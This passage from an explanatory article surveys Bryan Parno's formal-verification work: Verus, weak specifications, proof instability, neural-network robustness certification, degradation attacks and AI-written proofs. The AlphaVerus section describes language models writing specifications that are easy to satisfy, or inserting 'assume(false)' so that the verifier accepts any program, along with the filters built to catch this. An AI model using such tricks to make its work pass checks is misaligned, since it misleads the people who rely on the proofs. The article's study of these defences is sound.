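Parno focused on these tools in his 2026 keynote, presenting Verus as the basis of a "practical ecosystem" of provably correct and secure code. According to the abstract, the verified implementations work with existing software, took less effort to verify than earlier ones and match unverified industrial code in complete tests.

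Parno also wants people without expertise in verification to be able to use such tools. Burns reports in *Enabling Developers to Write Provably Correct Software* that Parno, Heule, Ruben Martins and Jeremy Avigad received a grant for this from PROVERS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The programme also aims to reduce the work of repairing proofs when software changes.

### Wrong specifications and unverified surroundings

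Code that passes the check can still behave incorrectly, because the specification may not express what its writers intended, and the code also depends on software and hardware outside the proof. Parno's statement to Burns that if the check passes, "we know that the code will behave as intended" is therefore too strong.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated both problems in 2017. They examined three verified distributed systems, including IronFleet, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in unverified code connecting the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. They found no errors in the verified protocols themselves. That is good evidence that the proofs worked, but some of the 16 bugs could crash a server or give users wrong results.

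*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) recounts a flaw in IronFleet's specification, which did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. The code did so anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues removed its check for duplicate requests, the program still passed verification. If a bank ran the altered program, a customer might pay the same bill twice.

Weak specifications are common in collections of small verified programs. Silva and colleagues tested each specification by looking for a second program that satisfied it but gave a different answer. One specification, for a program that counts the extra rungs a ladder needs, required only that the answer be zero or more. The team replaced the whole program with one that returned 0, and Dafny accepted it. In one benchmark, 70.2% of the single-method programs whose specifications were labeled "strong" actually had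 weak ones. These were small exercises, so the rate for carefully designed systems may be much lower.

Parno's group can reply that a short specification is easier to review than the code. The memory allocator's user-facing specification, for example, has 37 lines, while its code has 3,178. But another 245 lines describe the operating-system functions the allocator uses, and a mistake in those lines could also invalidate the guarantee. Errors in the specifications of internal functions are less dangerous because they often cause the proofs of other functions to fail. The risk is greatest at the top level, where no other proof depends on the specification.

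Users of Verus must also trust Verus itself, the solver and the Rust compiler. Ironclad did not require trust in a compiler, so in this respect Verus offers a weaker guarantee in exchange for convenience. Individual projects can add further assumptions. In *Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming*, Hart (2026) used Verus to verify a numerical optimisation program, with proofs written by an AI model, but assumed exact arithmetic, whereas real computers round their results.

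Parno has recently worked on reducing the need to trust the solver. He, Amar Shah, Heule and others built Sundance, a solver for program verification (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026). It has 13,612 lines of code, compared with Z3's 519,367, and whenever it reports success it produces a proof that a separate program can check. In a test on 4,086 Verus queries not used during development, Sundance solved 90.2% within a minute, while Z3 solved 97.7% when it also had to produce proofs. All the queries came from projects that Z3 had already verified, which gave Z3 an advantage.

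### Proofs that break after irrelevant changes

A proof can also fail after a trivial change, such as renaming a variable. SMT solvers use rules of thumb to choose what to try next, and the change can alter those choices so that the solver runs out of time. The programmer then has to repair the proof even though the code is still correct.

Parno, Yi Zhou, Heule and others built Mariposa (2023) to measure this instability. It makes many versions of a query by renaming its symbols, reordering its statements or changing the solver's random starting point. None of these changes affects whether the query is provable, so a proof that succeeds on some versions and fails on others is unstable. A minority of the proofs in the large projects they tested were unstable. The Mariposa collection includes 11,674 queries from Dafny projects, so if even 1% of them were unstable, more than 100 proofs could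 break.

The group's later papers describe several remedies. One method (2024) removes irrelevant facts from a query before it reaches the solver, since most of the facts in a typical query are not needed for its proof. Another tool from the same year automates common steps in debugging failed proofs. Cazamariposas (2025) looks for the statement that makes a proof unstable and suggests a change to it.

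Verus is also designed to reduce instability. It removes unreachable definitions from its queries and limits how freely the solver can apply statements about "all" values. It handles bit operations and multiplication of variables separately, because solvers often have trouble with them. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) reports Mariposa results for several Verus projects. All 363 queries from IronKV were stable. In Splinter, a storage system, 5 of 1,472 queries were unstable and the solver failed on another 9. When the researchers gave the solver more background facts automatically, which saves programmers work, instability rose slightly in most of the projects.

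## Research on neural networks and on code written by AI

In 2021 and 2022, Parno co-wrote three papers on proving properties of neural networks. He later worked on getting a language model to write ordinary programs together with proofs that they are correct. Nobody has to trust the model, because a verifier checks whatever it writes.

### Local robustness

An image classifier can label a picture correctly and then mislabel a copy that looks identical to a person. Researchers call such copies adversarial examples, and attackers can search for them deliberately. Local robustness rules them out around one particular input. A network F is locally robust at an input x, for a chosen distance ε, if

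F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance, computed over all the pixels. The images of handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set, have 28 × 28 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.25, an attacker may change one pixel by a quarter of its range, or all 784 pixels by just under 1% each.

Exact tools for checking local robustness relied on constraint solving and often could not handle networks with even a few hundred neurons. Faster approximate tools sometimes failed to certify inputs that were in fact robust. Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020) tried to make certification both fast and precise in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*, which appeared at a conference in 2021.

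Their method applies to networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the whole network is a linear function. The patterns of on and off therefore divide the inputs into regions with flat sides, and inside each region the boundary between two classes is flat too. Measuring the distance from a point to a flat boundary takes one short calculation, which graphics processors can do in bulk. The search starts in the region that contains x:

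1. Measure the distance from x to each decision boundary in the region. If one is within ε, find the nearest point on it. If the network gives that point a different class, x is not robust.
2. If no decision boundary is within ε, measure the distance to each side of the region, and put the neighbouring regions within reach in a queue.
3. Do the same for the next region in the queue. If the queue runs out, x is robust.

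A toy network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, and one ReLU neuron shows how this works. It assigns class A when the following score is positive and class B otherwise:

score = 25 − 3a − 4b + 3·max(0, a − 2)

Let x be the point (0, 0), which is in class A. The neuron switches on at a = 2, which creates two regions. In the first, the decision boundary is the line 3a + 4b = 25, at a distance of 5 from x. In the second, the score simplifies to 19 − 4b, so the boundary is b = 4.75. If ε is 4, the first boundary is too far away to matter, but the side at a = 2 is within ε, so the method searches the second region as well. The boundary there is 4.75 away, which is also more than ε, and the queue is now empty, so x is robust.

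If ε is 5.1, the first region's line is within ε of x. Its nearest point to x is (3, 4), but the line stops being the real boundary at a = 2, and the network still puts (3, 4) in class A. The real boundary is closest to x at (2, 4.75), about 5.15 away. So x is robust at ε = 5.1 but not at 5.2. The method returns "unknown" in both cases because it measures the distance to the whole infinite line, not just to the part inside the region. Deciding these cases would require the constraint solving that the method was designed to avoid. The paper includes a proof that the method is correct whenever it returns "robust" or "not robust".

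Fromherz and colleagues compared the method with two exact tools, GeoCert and MIP, on 100 test images per network, allowing up to two minutes per image. They used an ε of 0.25, or 0.1 for the colour photographs. The table gives the number of images certified as robust and the median time.

| Network | New method | GeoCert | MIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 3 layers of 20 neurons | 87 (0.012 s) | 82 (11 s) | 58 (97 s) |
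| Digits, 9 layers of 20 neurons | 44 (7.4 s) | 10 (over 120 s) | 0 (over 120 s) |
| Clothing, 20 layers of 100 neurons | 86 (0.057 s) | 42 (over 120 s) | 0 (over 120 s) |
| Colour photographs, convolutional network | 86 (0.058 s) | not supported | 0 (over 120 s) |

The last two networks had special training to make them easier to verify, which made the convolutional one less accurate. Of the 13 images that the method did not certify on the smallest network, 8 were not robust, 4 were "unknown" and 1 timed out.

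The advantage was less clear when the team instead limited the largest change to any single pixel. A rival method called ERAN, used with a constraint solver, gave a definite answer for all 100 images on each of six networks, while the new method left between 4 and 8 unknown on each. The new method was still up to 100 times faster than ERAN on networks trained for verification, but slower on one of the others.

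Even a perfect certificate of this kind does not guarantee safe behaviour. The network for colour photographs was certifiably robust on 86 images, but its answers were correct on only 27 of them. A certificate also covers only one input and its close neighbours. It does not cover a photograph of the same object from another angle, because nearly every pixel differs. Robustness concerns only whether the output changes, so a system that does something dangerous for an input and all its close neighbours still counts as robust.

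### Self-correcting networks and degradation attacks

A safety rule can instead state directly what a network must not do. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, originally used a two-gigabyte table to choose among five pieces of advice: steer weakly or strongly to the left or right, or do nothing because the aircraft is clear of conflict. The table was too big for many aircraft, so researchers replaced it with 45 small neural networks that only approximate it. Other researchers had shown that these networks broke some of the developers' safety rules. One rule is that "clear of conflict" must not get the highest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

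Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, enforced such rules with an extra layer at the end of the network. Each rule restricts the order of the output scores when the input meets a certain condition. If the condition holds and the scores break the rule, the layer reorders them. For example, if "clear of conflict" scores highest and "weak left" second while an aircraft approaches head-on, the layer must move "clear of conflict" below at least one other option. It changes the original order as little as it can and always keeps the network's first choice if any permitted order allows this.

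The guarantee holds for every input, however large the network, because the layer uses only the rules, the input and the final scores. In tests, the layer added 0.26 to 0.82 milliseconds. The network returns an answer except where the rules contradict each other.

Nine of the ten published ACAS Xu rules fit this format. But they mostly forbid bad advice without identifying good advice, so the choice among the remaining options depends on what the network learned. An aircraft could obey the rule about head-on traffic and still steer the wrong way. Rules about the order of a few scores are also much easier to write than, for example, a rule against giving harmful medical advice.

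The third paper, *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), exposed a weakness in using robustness certificates while a system is running. A certified classifier typically rejects any input at which it cannot prove local robustness, since an attacker may have altered it. The paper showed that an attacker can exploit this by altering inputs the classifier could otherwise have classified correctly, so that it rejects them. The attacks worked against the best certified defences of the time.

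Suppose an honest input lies 1.5ε from the nearest decision boundary. It is robust at ε, so the classifier accepts it. An attacker who moves it by ε towards the boundary leaves it 0.5ε away, still in the correct class but no longer robust, so the classifier rejects it. To be safe from this attack, an honest input has to be robust at 2ε, twice the certified distance. For an aircraft that needs advice at once, a rejection can be as harmful as a wrong answer.

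The field has moved on since all three papers were published. Several of Parno's co-authors defended it in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023), arguing that certification was still worthwhile. The leading verifier of recent years, α,β-CROWN, grew out of one of the fast approximate methods and has repeatedly won the field's annual competition. It splits a hard case into easier ones until quick estimates settle each one. In 2025 such tools still worked on networks far smaller than the large language models in everyday use. The large AI-written software proofs of 2026 concern ordinary programs rather than neural networks.

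### AlphaVerus

Language models can write plausible code with subtle bugs and security flaws. Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024), in *AlphaVerus*, had a model write a proof along with the code, so that Verus could reject anything incorrect. The obstacle was a lack of examples to learn from, as Verus had fewer than ten public repositories. Dafny, which is older, had a benchmark of 562 verified programs. The team had Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, translate these into Verus, and used its successes as examples in later prompts. They did not retrain the model. Each round has four steps:

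1. The model writes many candidate translations of a Dafny program, including the specification and the proof. Verus checks them all.
2. If none passes, the system tries to repair the candidates that at least have valid syntax, using Verus's error messages.
3. Filters discard translations that pass the check without doing what the original program did.
4. The surviving translations and the successful repairs become examples for the next round.

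The repair step matters because a model that simply receives its own faulty program and an error message often fails to improve it. AlphaVerus therefore explores a tree of repairs. Each version of the program can lead to several new ones, and the system gives more attempts to the versions with higher scores:

score = (verified functions − α × errors − β × warnings) / all functions

The constants α and β set the size of the penalties. If α were 0.1, a program with two of its three functions verified and one error would score (2 − 0.1)/3, or about 0.63. A program with one function verified and three errors would score about 0.23. The search would favor the first program, though it could still return to the second.

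The filters guard against weak specifications. Because the model writes the specification during translation, it can produce one that is easy to satisfy, and one bad example in the prompt could lead to many more. The first filter applies fixed rules to catch known tricks, such as the statement `assume(false)`, which makes Verus accept any program. The second uses a model to check whether the translation matches the original. The third uses a model to look for a trivial program that satisfies the specification, such as one that returns an empty list. If that program passes, the system discards the translation.

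This last filter would probably have caught the ladder specification that accepted a program returning 0. It would be less likely to catch a subtler omission, like IronFleet's missing rule about duplicate requests, and comparing with the original doesn't help if the original has the same gap.

Aggarwal and colleagues then tested the model on Verified-HumanEval, a set of small programming problems that Parno and others had solved by hand in Verus. People had written the specifications for these problems, so the model could not weaken them. It produced correct code and a complete proof for 33% of the problems. No earlier method had solved any of them, and the model did better than methods built on GPT-4o, a larger commercial model.

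### How quickly the results were overtaken

A year later, *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI systems could prove real systems software correct. It collected 849 proof tasks from eight systems that people had already verified with Verus. Parno was not an author, but Natalie Neamtu had worked with him on the HumanEval problems, and Hawblitzel and Lorch were co-authors. The best combination of model and agent software completed over 80% of the tasks. It also completed over 90% of a separate set of proofs that human experts had not yet finished, so it could not have memorised the answers.

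The two percentages come from different tasks. AlphaVerus had to write both the program and the proof, while the agents in VeruSAGE received finished code and wrote only the proof. But that code came from real systems, and Parno's teams had spent months or years on proofs about such systems.

*Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (March 2026) describes a still larger project, in which agents wrote more than 100,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs in F\* and a related language over a few weeks, mostly under one person's supervision. The agents covered about 50 data structures and algorithms from a standard textbook.

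In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that the company's Claude model had written proofs about 123 existing open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of generated inputs to make them crash. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) puts the length of the proofs at 180 million lines. The work took a few weeks.

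The team turned existing crash tests into specifications. For each one, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries, assume a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, and do not rule out other bugs. A library could still return a wrong answer without crashing. Because the guarantee is narrow, the specification is easy to state and hard to get subtly wrong. The team also worked on compiled code, so, as with Ironclad, users need not trust the compiler.

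The proofs were written for another tool, Rocq, but the project also used Verus. Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python, with a Verus proof that it follows a formal specification of how Python behaves. That specification could be wrong, so the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

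Concurrent code remains harder for agents. In *VerusWeave*, Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026) removed parts of proofs from concurrent Verus programs, including the node-replication library and memory allocator from the 2024 Verus paper. Four agent programs running GPT-5.6 Luna filled 75–85% of single gaps but completed only 29–47% of whole modules with several gaps. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and medium reasoning effort, so these figures may understate what agents can do.

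### People and specifications

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit*, a prototype built with Microsoft Research and published in November 2026, uses Verus to check code written by AI agents. Before an agent writes anything, the tool prompts the team to describe what the software should do and records the answers in plain language, which two people must approve. The tool turns what it can into a Verus specification, which the agent's code must provably meet, and tests the rest, such as the user interface.

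GitHub Next calls it "vibe verification" when a model writes its own specification and then proves it. Such specifications tend to rule out almost nothing. AlphaVerus used automatic filters to guard against this, while PDD Kit relies on people to approve the intent. People can notice a missing requirement that no filter checks for, but they can also approve a long document without reading it closely, much as reviewers now skim code.

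Parno does not appear to have spoken publicly about AI risk, alignment or the regulation of AI.
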